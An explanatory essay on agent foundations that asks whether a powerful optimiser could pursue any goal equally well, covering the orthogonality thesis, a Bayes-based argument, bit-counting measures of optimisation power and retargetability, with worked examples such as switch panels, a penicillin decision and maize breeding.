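# Value-independence of optimisation: can a powerful optimiser pursue any goal equally well, and does Bayesian inference show that it can?

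## The claim that a powerful optimiser could pursue any goal

An optimisation process moves part of the world towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. Chess players and engineers do this, and so does natural selection, though very slowly. An optimiser is value-independent if it would be just as powerful whatever goal it had. Writers on artificial agents often assume that a machine able to outplan humanity in pursuit of one goal could do so equally well for another. Whether they are right is a question for decision theory and for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they could work.

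In 2012, readers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008), a short essay that describes intelligence as the ability to steer the future into regions an agent prefers. One reader wanted a definition of optimisation that would include human minds, evolution and the chess computer Deep Blue, but exclude a rock on the ground or water running downhill. Another replied that "value-independence" was part of what people on the forum had in mind. According to this commenter, when they spoke of artificial general intelligence, they pictured a process that "can optimize for paperclips, or shoes, or smileyfaces, or satisfied humans" equally powerfully. The commenter added that gravity does not seem to have this property, and that an imaginary paperclip-making machine "might or might not".

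The same commenter suggested that this picture probably came from the forum's attention to Bayes' theorem, "which is entirely domain-independent, as the core of intelligence/optimization". People there generally assumed that anything so effective must run on generalisable algorithms, and the commenter could not recall anyone discussing a powerful optimiser that was not general. The commenter thought the forum conflated an interest in Bayes with an interest in optimisation, though the two are separate in principle. The reader who had asked for the definition objected that evolution looks like a clear case of optimisation, yet nobody can reprogram it to make paperclips.

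### The terms of the claim

A preference ordering ranks outcomes. Yudkowsky writes A < B ~ C < D ~ E for an agent that prefers B or C to A, prefers D or E to B or C, and is indifferent between B and C and between D and E. A chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Knowing an optimiser's ordering can make its results predictable even when its actions are not. *Belief in Intelligence*, the previous post in Yudkowsky's series, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

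When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them isn't enough to decide what to do. A participant in the 2012 discussion gave the example of a satellite launch: success is best, scrapping the project is middling, and a botched launch is worst. Whether the agency should launch with a 70% chance of success depends on how much worse scrapping is than success, which a utility function represents by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose a successful launch has a utility of 1 and a botched launch 0. Launching then has an expected utility of 0.7, so an agency that values scrapping at 0.5 should launch and one that values it at 0.8 should scrap, even though both rank the three outcomes in the same order.

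The sum in that example is an expected utility, which is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. The online textbook chapter *Expected Utility Maximization* illustrates it with a choice between a charity that will certainly save one person and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is the number of lives saved, the expected utilities are 1 and 10.

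A probability, in this setting, is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The prior is the confidence an agent has in a hypothesis before it sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the confidence it should have afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H) is the prior and P(H|E) the posterior. P(E|H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses being considered. *The Nines Deck and Non-Monotonic Probability Changes* calculates a likelihood using a "High Deck" of 55 cards that contains nine 9s, so the probability of drawing a 9 from it is 9/55. Suppose that a player holds either this deck or another of 55 cards with only two 9s, thinks the two equally likely, and draws a 9. The equal priors cancel,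 and the posterior for the High Deck is 9/(9 + 2), or about 82%. This posterior is the same whether the player has bet on the High Deck, has bet against it, or has no stake, and the Bayesian argument for value-independence relies on this.

A world model is an agent's internal representation of what would follow from its actions, and in the simplest case it is a table. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, describes an ideal Bayesian decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function, and a table that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. Suppose someone's sister has pneumonia, and she lives with probability 0.9 if she is given penicillin and 0.3 if she isn't. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so the system gives her the drug. Swapping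 the two utilities reverses the goal without changing any probability in the table. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.1 and withholding it 0.7, so the system withholds it.

The sister's survival is a final goal here, pursued for its own sake. Giving penicillin is an instrumental goal, a means to that end. An agent that came to believe penicillin caused pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even though its utility function hadn't changed, which is why the post locates instrumental value in the probabilities. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls something a convergent instrumental goal if it is useful for a wide range of final goals. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is such a goal, but also finds that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something substantial about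 its final goals.

The standard example of an alien final goal is the paperclip maximiser, or "Clippy", an imagined agent whose utility function counts paperclips. It cares about science, money and human beings only to the extent that they affect the number of paperclips.

### Four claims in one sentence

"A powerful optimiser could pursue any goal" can mean several things, and evidence for one reading is not evidence for the next.

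The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Its most modest version, weak orthogonality, is that for any goal, an intelligent agent with that goal could exist. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats this as a claim about the whole space of possible designs, which must contain at least one such agent for each goal. The entry grants that particular designs may be unable to pursue some goals. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to pursue large diamonds in the outside world.

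The claim that one machine could pursue any goal is stronger than the claim that for every goal there is some machine that could pursue it. The second could be true without the first, just as every lock can have a key without there being a master key. *Orthogonality is expensive* similarly distinguishes orthogonality in design, where builders can construct an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a working agent can switch between goals. The penicillin system has the runtime kind, as does any planner that keeps its world model, its search for plans and its reward function separate. Many trained systems lack it. An agent that has learned which action to take in each situation, without planning, may do very badly when the reward changes, because the old reward shaped everything it learned. This property is usually called retargetability, meaning how small a change is enough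 to make a system optimise for a different target.

The question of value-independence proper is whether a machine that accepts a new goal is as powerful as before. The penicillin system shows that we cannot assume it is. Its best action had a 0.9 chance of bringing about the preferred outcome under the original goal, and a 0.7 chance under the reversed goal. The system reasons in the same way both times, but the available actions serve the original goal better. Whether this is a loss of power depends on how one measures power and against what baseline.

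People who agree that paperclip maximisers are possible still disagree about how much an agent's goal might limit its power. In the comments on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and reach about the same level of technology. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter test, in which the ratio of efficiencies approaches 1 as the systems grow more sophisticated. He also thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if the test required only 50% efficiency. Both tests compare separate agents, each of which may be designed for its own goal, so an agent could pass either test and still lose most of its ability if someone gave it a different goal.

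The last reading is about where goals come from. On this reading, real processes of design, training or competition don't favour any goal over others, so one should expect a machine to pursue paperclips about as readily as anything else. Value-independence doesn't support this. Every machine on the market could be fully value-independent, and nearly all of them could still have the same goal because buyers want it or training rewards it. A process could also produce specialists for every possible goal, none of which could switch to another. Arbital uses the name "pragmatic inevitability" for the extreme opposite of this reading, the view that almost all humanly feasible methods of development lead to agents that behave as if they were optimising one particular goal.

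*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) concedes that a paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among possible minds, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would favour agents whose goals involve intelligence itself and keeping options open. These positions are consistent because the first is about which agents are possible and the second is about how common they would be. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticises writers who establish the possibility and then proceed as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice. According to the post, this leads them to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair where writers do argue this way, because a proof that paperclip maximisers are possible rules out a probability of zero but does very little else to establish how likely they are.

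### The argument from Bayes' theorem

The 2012 commenter was explaining a habit of thought, and doing so with some doubt, rather than defending it. Laid out as an argument for value-independence, the habit looks like this:

1. Powerful optimisers use general methods.
2. The core general method is Bayesian inference.
3. Bayesian inference makes no reference to goals.
4. Therefore an optimiser's power does not depend on its goal.

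Premise 1 is a generalisation about powerful optimisers, and known cases such as evolution can count for or against it. It is also ambiguous between generality across subjects and generality across goals. A domain-general method applies unchanged to any subject matter, but an agent might have that kind of generality and still be tied to a single goal. For example, a researcher might learn chemistry, patent law and accountancy to cure one disease, but be unwilling to do any of it for another purpose. The argument relies on premise 3 to get from generality across subjects to generality across goals.

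The boldest source for premise 2 is *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, another of Yudkowsky's essays. He argues that if a mind starts with no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits of it, the mind must have met evidence in between and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' theorem requires. Otherwise the information would have come from nothing, which Yudkowsky regards as a breach of the second law of thermodynamics. He concludes that any part of a thought process that helps find the truth must have at least a little Bayesian structure.

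"At least a little" is much less than premise 2 needs. A process could satisfy the essay's condition and still owe most of its success to shortcuts suited to the particular problem. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) accepts that exact Bayesian updating is impossible outside small, formal domains, and treats it as an ideal for other methods to approximate. The essay's claim is also confined to finding the truth. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, saying that Bayes supplied the mathematics for the first half of cognition, working out the state of the world, and asking about the second half, acting on the world to achieve goals. The reader's own answer was that, with enough computing power and complete knowledge, one could use brute force to simulate everything the optimiser might do and pick the option with the highest expected utility.

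Premise 3 is the safest of the three if it refers only to the theorem. The formula has no term for utility, and the card player's probability of 9/11 does not depend on the player's bets. The premise is more doubtful as a description of creatures that learn. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that classical decision theory assumes that the variables for knowledge are independent of the variables for utility. It disputes that this holds for real intelligence, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. The two points are compatible because the theorem determines only what to conclude from given evidence, and an organism must decide on some other basis which evidence to look for.

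Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises describe a method at the core of an optimiser and the conclusion is about the power of the whole optimiser. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else that contributes to power, such as the choice of hypotheses, the search for plans or the division of computing time, depends on the goal. The penicillin system meets this condition because it has only two actions, two outcomes and a finished table of probabilities, so it can score every option. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* says that scoring every option stops working once a plan is a sequence of acts, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A planner with limited time has to leave nearly all of them unexamined, and which ones it can safely skip depends on its goal.

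## How optimisation power is measured, and whether it can be equal across goals

Claiming that an optimiser would be equally powerful whether its goal was paperclips or shoes requires a measure of power that is comparable across both goals. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Optimization* and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires the optimiser's preference ordering and a way to count possible outcomes.

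### Counting in bits

First, count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser achieved. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Then take the negative logarithm to base 2:

power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes)

Each extra bit means a target half the size, and a one-in-a-million target is worth about 20 bits.

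A panel of eight on-off switches has 2⁸ = 256 possible settings. Suppose a machine is given a goal and chooses the best setting for it. If the goal is "all on", only one of the 256 settings satisfies it, so the machine scores 8 bits. If the goal is "as many on as possible" and a faulty machine leaves one switch off, nine settings are at least as good as the result, so it scores 4.8 bits. Achieving "first switch on" scores 1 bit, because half of all settings satisfy it. Achieving "at least one on" scores about 0.006 bits, because 255 of the 256 settings satisfy it, and no machine can score higher on that goal. A machine that works perfectly each time therefore scores over a thousand times more on "all on" than on "at least one on".

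A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a more extreme example. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip can score only about one bit of optimisation power, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

Most possible goals have low ceilings. Suppose someone creates a yes-or-no goal for the panel by tossing a coin for each of the 256 settings to decide whether it is acceptable. About half the settings will be acceptable, so the goal's ceiling will be about one bit. There are about 10⁷⁷ yes-or-no goals for the panel, and only the 256 with exactly one acceptable setting have a ceiling of 8 bits.

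### Two ways to level the scores

One could compare only goals whose targets are equally small. The machine scores 8 bits on each of the 256 goals that only one setting satisfies, so it is perfectly value-independent within that group.

*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) offers a more general version for AI training. It considers a procedure that can produce a system for any goal, and it scores each system in bits. It proposes that the procedure treats goals equally if the standard deviation of these scores is small over some chosen set of goals. The post's example of unequal treatment is an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive asks, but is much better at making Google money than at leaving the world in a good state, so his other values could lose out even though the AI is loyal to him.

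The result depends on which goals are in the set. The post acknowledges that "flat" goals, for which all results beyond some point are equally good, cause problems. It suggests including only goals for which a stricter selection of actions always gives a better expected result. On the panel, the strictest possible selection is a single setting, so this rule leaves only the goals that have one best setting, even if some worse settings tie with each other. The machine scores 8 bits on each of these goals. The rule also excludes many ordinary goals, including the coin goal and any other goal that an agent can fully achieve in more than one way.

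Two goals with the same score in bits can require very different amounts of searching from a particular machine. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks for a machine that outputs ten million bits. Only two strings alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, so producing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so producing a song scores lower, yet a few lines of code can write the alternating string and the song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy because people immediately think of a short program for it. Someone who could only try random strings, with a tester that answered yes or no to each, would find the song easier. He is right about random search, but useful optimisers don't search at random.

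One could instead divide each score by the highest score possible for that goal. The machine then scores 100% for both goals, with 8 out of 8 for "all on" and 0.006 out of 0.006 for "at least one on". The penicillin system, which can save the sister with probability 0.9 but let her die with probability only 0.7, also scores 100% for both, because nothing better was available. Alex Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) points out that the plain bits measure doesn't reflect how much better the missed outcomes were. Dividing by the highest possible score partly corrects this.

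Scoring machines by the fraction of the maximum they achieve can make an incompetent machine look like a specialist. A machine that sets the switches at random has no ability, but it satisfies "at least one on" 255 times in 256, so it averages 99.6% of the maximum for that goal and 0.4% for "all on". The score also can't be calculated for an open-ended goal such as making paperclips, because nobody knows the maximum. And any system that always picks the best of its options automatically counts as equally capable at every goal, even if much less can be achieved for some goals than for others.

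### The choice of baseline

Counting all outcomes equally makes little sense when some are far likelier than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability if the agent doesn't act or takes some standard action. An outcome's score is the negative logarithm of the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good. An action's score is the average score of the outcomes it might lead to.

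In the penicillin case, the choice of default determines which goal the system is better at. Suppose the default is a coin toss between giving and withholding the drug, so that the sister lives with probability 0.6. Her survival then counts as 0.74 bits, and giving the drug scores 0.66 bits on average. Her death counts as 1.32 bits, and withholding the drug scores 0.93 bits on average. By this measure, the system is more powerful when its goal is her death. If the default is instead to do nothing, she lives with probability 0.3. Giving the drug then scores an average of 1.56 bits when the goal is her survival, and withholding it scores an average of 0.36 bits when the goal is her death, so the system is more powerful when its goal is her survival.

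Altair could not satisfactorily define what would happen "in the absence of" an optimiser, especially one such as evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. A paralysed person would then not count as less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm, since no signal from the brain could raise it. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive, since a car with random controls jerks about and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still.

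*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* suggests a baseline that gives more weight to simple policies. On a panel of a million switches, a very short program can produce "all on", so achieving that pattern counts as few bits of optimisation. An arbitrary pattern counts as about a million bits, because a program has to list it switch by switch. If all patterns had equal weight, both would count as exactly a million. A commenter pointed out that a machine that served every goal equally well would get different scores for different goals under this baseline, because it must contain a description of its goal and some descriptions are longer. The post's author agreed that the scores should be corrected for this.

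### Goals that leave nowhere to put disorder

Yudkowsky himself names a kind of goal that no optimiser could achieve, which is to reduce the total disorder of a system and its surroundings. If a switch might be in either position, forcing it on removes one bit of disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit to appear elsewhere, for instance in a photon of waste heat. Forcing all eight switches on moves at least eight bits of disorder into the surroundings. This usually doesn't matter, because nobody cares what happens to the photons.

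Now suppose an agent also cares about the exact state of the surroundings, including its own memory, and only one combined state of switches and surroundings will satisfy it. The 256 possible starting positions must lead to 256 different combined states, because the laws of physics do not merge distinct states into one. At most one of these can be the target, so if the starting positions are equally likely, the agent has at most a 1 in 256 chance of success, however clever it is.

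Yudkowsky calls such preferences "maxentropy preferences" and compares having them in an ordered universe to having ordered preferences in a completely disordered one. The exception is narrow in practice, because goals such as making paperclips, shoes or satisfied humans ignore waste heat, and an agent that cared only slightly about the heat could still make a net gain by its own preferences. But it means that no optimiser can be value-independent over every goal.

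### What utilities add

The bits measure uses only how an agent ranks outcomes, and the satellite launch example showed that a ranking cannot settle choices between gambles. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that, for the same reason, a ranking alone cannot always show which of two agents has done better when their results are uncertain, so that comparison requires utilities.

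Utilities have no natural unit or zero point, though. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 5, or adding 3 to them, leaves its choices unchanged. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky gives this as his reason for not defining intelligence as the average utility an agent achieves. Such a definition could compare one agent's performance on two occasions, but not two agents with different utility functions.

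*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, investigates whether a better measure could get round the problem. It lists six requirements:

1. Small changes in probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
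4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an action amounts to a gamble between two others, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by the odds.

The post proves that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the agent's expected utility, with the zero point at the default level and some rule for choosing the scale. Requirement 6 means that the score must be an average of numbers attached to individual outcomes. Requirement 5 means that this score must rank every gamble exactly as the agent's expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the agent's utilities, up to a choice of unit and zero point. Requirement 4 fixes the zero point, but the unit remains open. The post treats this as moderately strong evidence against finding an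 interesting measure that meets all six, but allows that some subtler choice of scale might be useful.

Comparisons between goals depend on the scale used. The table shows the perfect machine's scores on four goals, with a random setting as the default. "Gain" is how much the machine raises expected utility above the default. For a yes-or-no goal, utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For "as many on as possible", utility is the number of switches on.

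| Goal | Bits | Gain ÷ (best − worst) | Gain ÷ standard deviation | Gain ÷ (best − default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | 8 | 0.996 | 16 | 1 |
| As many on as possible | 8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| First switch on | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one on | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1 |

Leaving aside degenerate cases, such as a goal for which all outcomes are equally good, each of the last three columns meets the six requirements. A commenter on Altair's post proposed dividing by the standard deviation, and on that scale the machine is hundreds of times more powerful with one goal than with another. Dividing by the gap between the best outcome and the default makes the machine's power exactly value-independent. The requirements don't favour either scale. Choosing one means deciding which gains count as equal across different goals, so much of what the claim of value-independence was supposed to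 assert is settled by convention.

Yudkowsky's own measure fails requirements 1, 4 and 5. The penicillin case shows that it fails requirement 4, because the system earned 0.36 bits for doing nothing when doing nothing was the default.

A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned requirements 4 and 5, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimisation than doing a menial job, just because the job might earn more for someone who wants money. One of the post's authors replied that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. Their disagreement depends on whether power means the ability to do difficult things, which favours the reader, or success in getting what one wants, which favours the reply.

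The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's alternative, also in *Optimisation Measures*, drops requirement 6. It credits an agent with the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would have produced an equally good expected result. Disturbance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the difference between one probability distribution and another in bits. Suppose the goal is to have as many switches on as possible, and a machine always leaves the eighth off and the others on. Forcing the panel into one exact setting is a disturbance of 8 bits. But leaving each switch on with probability 7/8 would give the same expected number of switches on, seven, with a disturbance of only 3.65 bits. The machine is credited with only 3.65 bits because the rest of its disturbance does not improve the expected result.

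On this measure, an agent that does nothing scores zero and rescaling its utilities doesn't change its score, so different goals have a common unit. However, individual outcomes no longer have scores that average to the total. The maximum score also depends on the goal again, since a perfect machine scores 8 bits for "all on" and 0.006 bits for "at least one on".

### Is gravity a perfect optimiser?

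All these measures require knowing what the optimiser prefers. In the 2012 thread *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, the commenter who brought up value-independence was willing to call gravity an optimiser for bringing masses together, but a weak one because many masses stay apart. The reader who wanted a definition replied that gravity is extremely good at making masses move in straight lines through curved spacetime. One can always declare whatever a process ends up doing to have been its target, which would make a panel with its switches wired permanently on a perfect optimiser for "all on".

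The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar point in a comment on *Optimization*, that any behaviour optimises something unless one restricts the preferences a process might have. Yudkowsky answered that crediting a process with a goal should make events easier to predict or, equivalently, shorten their description. Suppose the panel comes up as 10110010, with 1 for on. Stating that something wanted this setting takes eight bits and saves eight, so the description gets no shorter. If the same setting comes up a hundred times, one can predict the later results from the supposed goal, but also from the statement that the panel always shows 10110010. A goal explains more if people keep interfering, by cutting a wire or flipping a switch back, and the panel still reaches 10110010 by a route they did not predict.

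This test rules out the wired panel as an optimiser, and it counts against gravity wherever the laws of motion already predict the result. But the test depends on how much the observer knows, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict human brains as if they were machinery, without needing to mention human goals.

The 2012 commenter instead replied that when people call evolution or a human-level intelligence an optimiser, they mean that it has a lot of power over a wide range of targets. The other reader thought this too easy to cheat, because anyone can divide one target into many small ones and claim a wide range. The commenter answered that dividing a target this way does not widen the range, just as investing each dollar separately in the same company's stock does not diversify a portfolio.

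One way to make this answer precise is to count only goals that exclude each other, such as "all switches on" and "all switches off". The wired panel achieves eight goals, "first switch on", "second switch on" and so on, but one setting satisfies them all, so its range is one. The machine that reads its goal from a card has a range of 256. This count makes sense only for a system that someone can redirect, so it measures retargetability as well as power.

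### Intelligence, resources and power

*Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Yudkowsky observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Cross-domain" means across a range of subjects, so an agent with one unchangeable goal could fully satisfy the definition.

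The word "efficient" is included because bits alone don't measure the resources an optimiser uses. Trying all 256 settings always finds the best one, and a commenter on *Optimization* complained that exhaustive search usually scores highest if time and resources are ignored. In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already includes resources such as computing cycles and memory. This is true when resource use affects the outcome. For example, a machine that is still calculating at the deadline will leave the switches as they were. If computing is free and there is no deadline, the resources used don't affect the score.

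Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and recommended what economists call a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features, so that one could work out how much the output rises with each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably the better designed. Comparing each mind with random guessing supports his view. A trillion random guesses will typically find a one-in-a-trillion result, which is worth about 40 bits, so at one operation per guess the first mind does no better than chance. Getting 80 bits by chance would take about a trillion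 times as many guesses, but the second mind used only twice as many operations.

Yudkowsky still saw problems with production functions. If a mind would trade two units of processing for one of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using its processor. Market prices don't help, because they also depend on someone's valuations. A commenter added that whether something is a resource at all depends on the agent's ultimate goal. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This would leave some pairs unranked, which could easily include a paperclip maximiser and a shoe maximiser.

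In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His listener asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had really defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* had raised the same problem in 2008, and one later imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains far more optimisation power than Einstein has. Yudkowsky's requirement of efficiency is supposed to handle such cases by adjusting for resources such as money or an army, but Hanson's objection shows that nobody has a good way to do this.

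Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He doesn't discuss whether such power would survive a change of goal, but there is reason to doubt it. Officials who carry out a president's budget would probably refuse to turn the country's steel into paperclips. A commenter on his essay imagined thousands of copies of an AI working together, with a great physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people. Such a system would need less cooperation from others, so its power would depend less on whether they approved of its goal.

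## Optimisers that can be redirected, and whether power requires general methods

A machine that reads its goal from a card can aim for any setting of a switch panel, while a panel wired permanently on always ends up in the same setting. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) captures this difference in its definition of a retargetable system. Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The system is retargetable if a microscopic physical change could give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system.

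The definition applies to whole systems, so nothing outside the system does the optimising. Flint imagines sealing a building crew in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. The chamber tends to end up containing a finished house, and if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

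### Robots, balls and trees

Flint's example of a retargetable system is a robot moving a vase to a particular place. Changing the few memory registers that hold the destination makes the robot take the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is at the other extreme, since generally no microscopic change will make it settle in a different place. Flint puts a tree between the two. It grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but giving it leaves of a different shape would mean altering the DNA in all its cells at once. However, an edit to a few molecules could have changed every leaf when the tree was still a single fertilised cell.

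Robustness is a separate property. It measures how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be, before it stops heading for the same target. A tree can survive having its trunk cut through, while one flipped bit in critical code may disable a robot. Making a system more robust in one respect can make it easier to redirect. A barrier can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball there can lift it over. Reversing one sign in the robot's code, however, would make it carry the ball to the highest point, a vulnerability that is absent when the ball rolls on its own.

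Retargetability doesn't imply value-independence either. A robot might accept any room in a building as its destination, but often fall when the room is upstairs. Whether this robot counts as retargetable depends on which of two wordings in Flint's essay we use. In the main text, the altered system must still be an optimising system, which the robot is, if a poor one. In the conclusion, it must be an "equally robust" one, which the robot isn't. The first wording is more useful here, because it separates how easily someone can redirect a system from how much ability the system loses. A system can also be hard to redirect but lose no ability when it is redirected. If a planner's goal is etched into a chip, no microscopic change will redirect it, but it may work just as well after a technician replaces the chip.

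A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that an optimising system is what mathematicians already call a dynamical system with an attractor, and that the definition leaves out learning. On the reviewer's account, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria spreading through a population can't do this, yet the reviewer thought Flint's definition would count them. Learning also helps explain why such small changes can redirect the robot. The registers contain only the name of a place, which is useless unless the robot has learned a map.

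### Chess engines, markets and natural selection

A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, so its goal depends on how it scores them. Reversing the sign of the scores makes it try to lose. The same search could pursue any goal that a programmer can define over positions, such as getting the king to the far side of the board. No small change would make it pursue paperclips, because it has no representation of anything off the board.

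Even a change of goal within chess can make the engine less capable. Many engines save time with a shortcut called null-move pruning. The engine works out what would happen if it skipped its turn. If its position would still be very good, it stops searching there, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. For a player trying to win, having the move is nearly always an advantage, so the assumption is usually safe. In the variant where the aim is to lose all of one's pieces, having to move is often a disadvantage, so the shortcut gives wrong answers. A programmer can switch it off, but the engine then can't search as deeply in the same time.

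A market is an optimising system in Flint's sense. If a flood destroys some bakeries, the price of bread rises and other bakers make more. Anyone with money can redirect a market. A billionaire who offered ten times the usual price for paperclips would soon divert a lot of steel wire into making them, and the physical change behind the offer might be a few altered numbers in a bank's computer. But although a market is very easy to redirect, it is not value-independent, because it serves some goals far better than others. It is good at supplying things that sellers can withhold from people who don't pay, but bad at supplying clean air, which everyone breathes whether they have paid or not.

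The 2012 objection that nobody can reprogram evolution to make paperclips relied on the fact that evolution only favours genes that do well in the environment. The commenter who had brought up value-independence agreed that evolution has a fixed target if the environment, including all the other living things in it, stays the same. But environments change, and the commenter suspected that people would be less inclined to call evolution an optimiser if environments usually stayed the same.

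Breeders change the target deliberately. In 1896, Cyril Hopkins at the University of Illinois began breeding two lines of maize from a single variety, keeping seed from the oiliest ears in one line and from the least oily in the other. The maize started at about 5% oil. After roughly a hundred generations, the first line had reached about 20% and the second was close to zero. Partway through, the experimenters reversed selection in some of the plants, and their oil content began to move the other way. Chemists use a similar method, called directed evolution, in which they randomly mutate the gene for an enzyme, test the variants for a property they want, and start the next round from the best. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, used it to make an enzyme function in a solvent that normally disables it.

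These cases are counterexamples to the claim that evolution has only one target, but they don't show that selection could target making paperclips. Selection can favour only existing variants that do slightly better than the others, and no maize plant is slightly better than its neighbours at making paperclips. Breeding also relies on a breeder who is easy to redirect, because a field of maize can't be retargeted by itself. If the breeder is told to "keep the oiliest ears", changing one word of the instruction redirects the whole system, but mainly because people can follow many different instructions.

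One could also argue that the target never changed, because selection in Hopkins's field still favoured whichever plants left the most descendants. On that description, evolution can't be retargeted, and breeders control only which traits lead to descendants. Both descriptions fit the facts, so whether evolution counts as retargetable depends partly on how one describes its target.

### Goal-completeness

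Liron Shapira's *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023) describes a much stronger property than retargetability. An AI is goal-complete if, given any goal, it will choose actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. Shapira compares this property to that of the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other computer's program. A system is Turing-complete if it can do the same, given enough memory and time.

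Shapira expects AI to develop as computing hardware did, towards a general engine for pursuing goals and a separate statement of the goal. In the 1970s, the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits that could do nothing else. Electric toothbrushes and microwave ovens now contain general-purpose chips, each with a program for its job. When Shapira wrote the post, he thought AI had not yet made this separation, but he regarded GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, as the furthest step towards it.

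A commenter asked about an AI that acts at random until it happens to achieve its goal. It seems to be goal-complete, because it will eventually achieve any goal. The commenter concluded that the interesting part of the definition was the word "effectively", and that the ability to accept any goal mattered less. The commenter also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems. Shapira agreed that such an AI was a degenerate case, but thought Turing-completeness had one too, in a machine that lists every possible output. Another commenter replied that a Turing machine has to halt, and that optimisation, unlike computation, has no single correct output.

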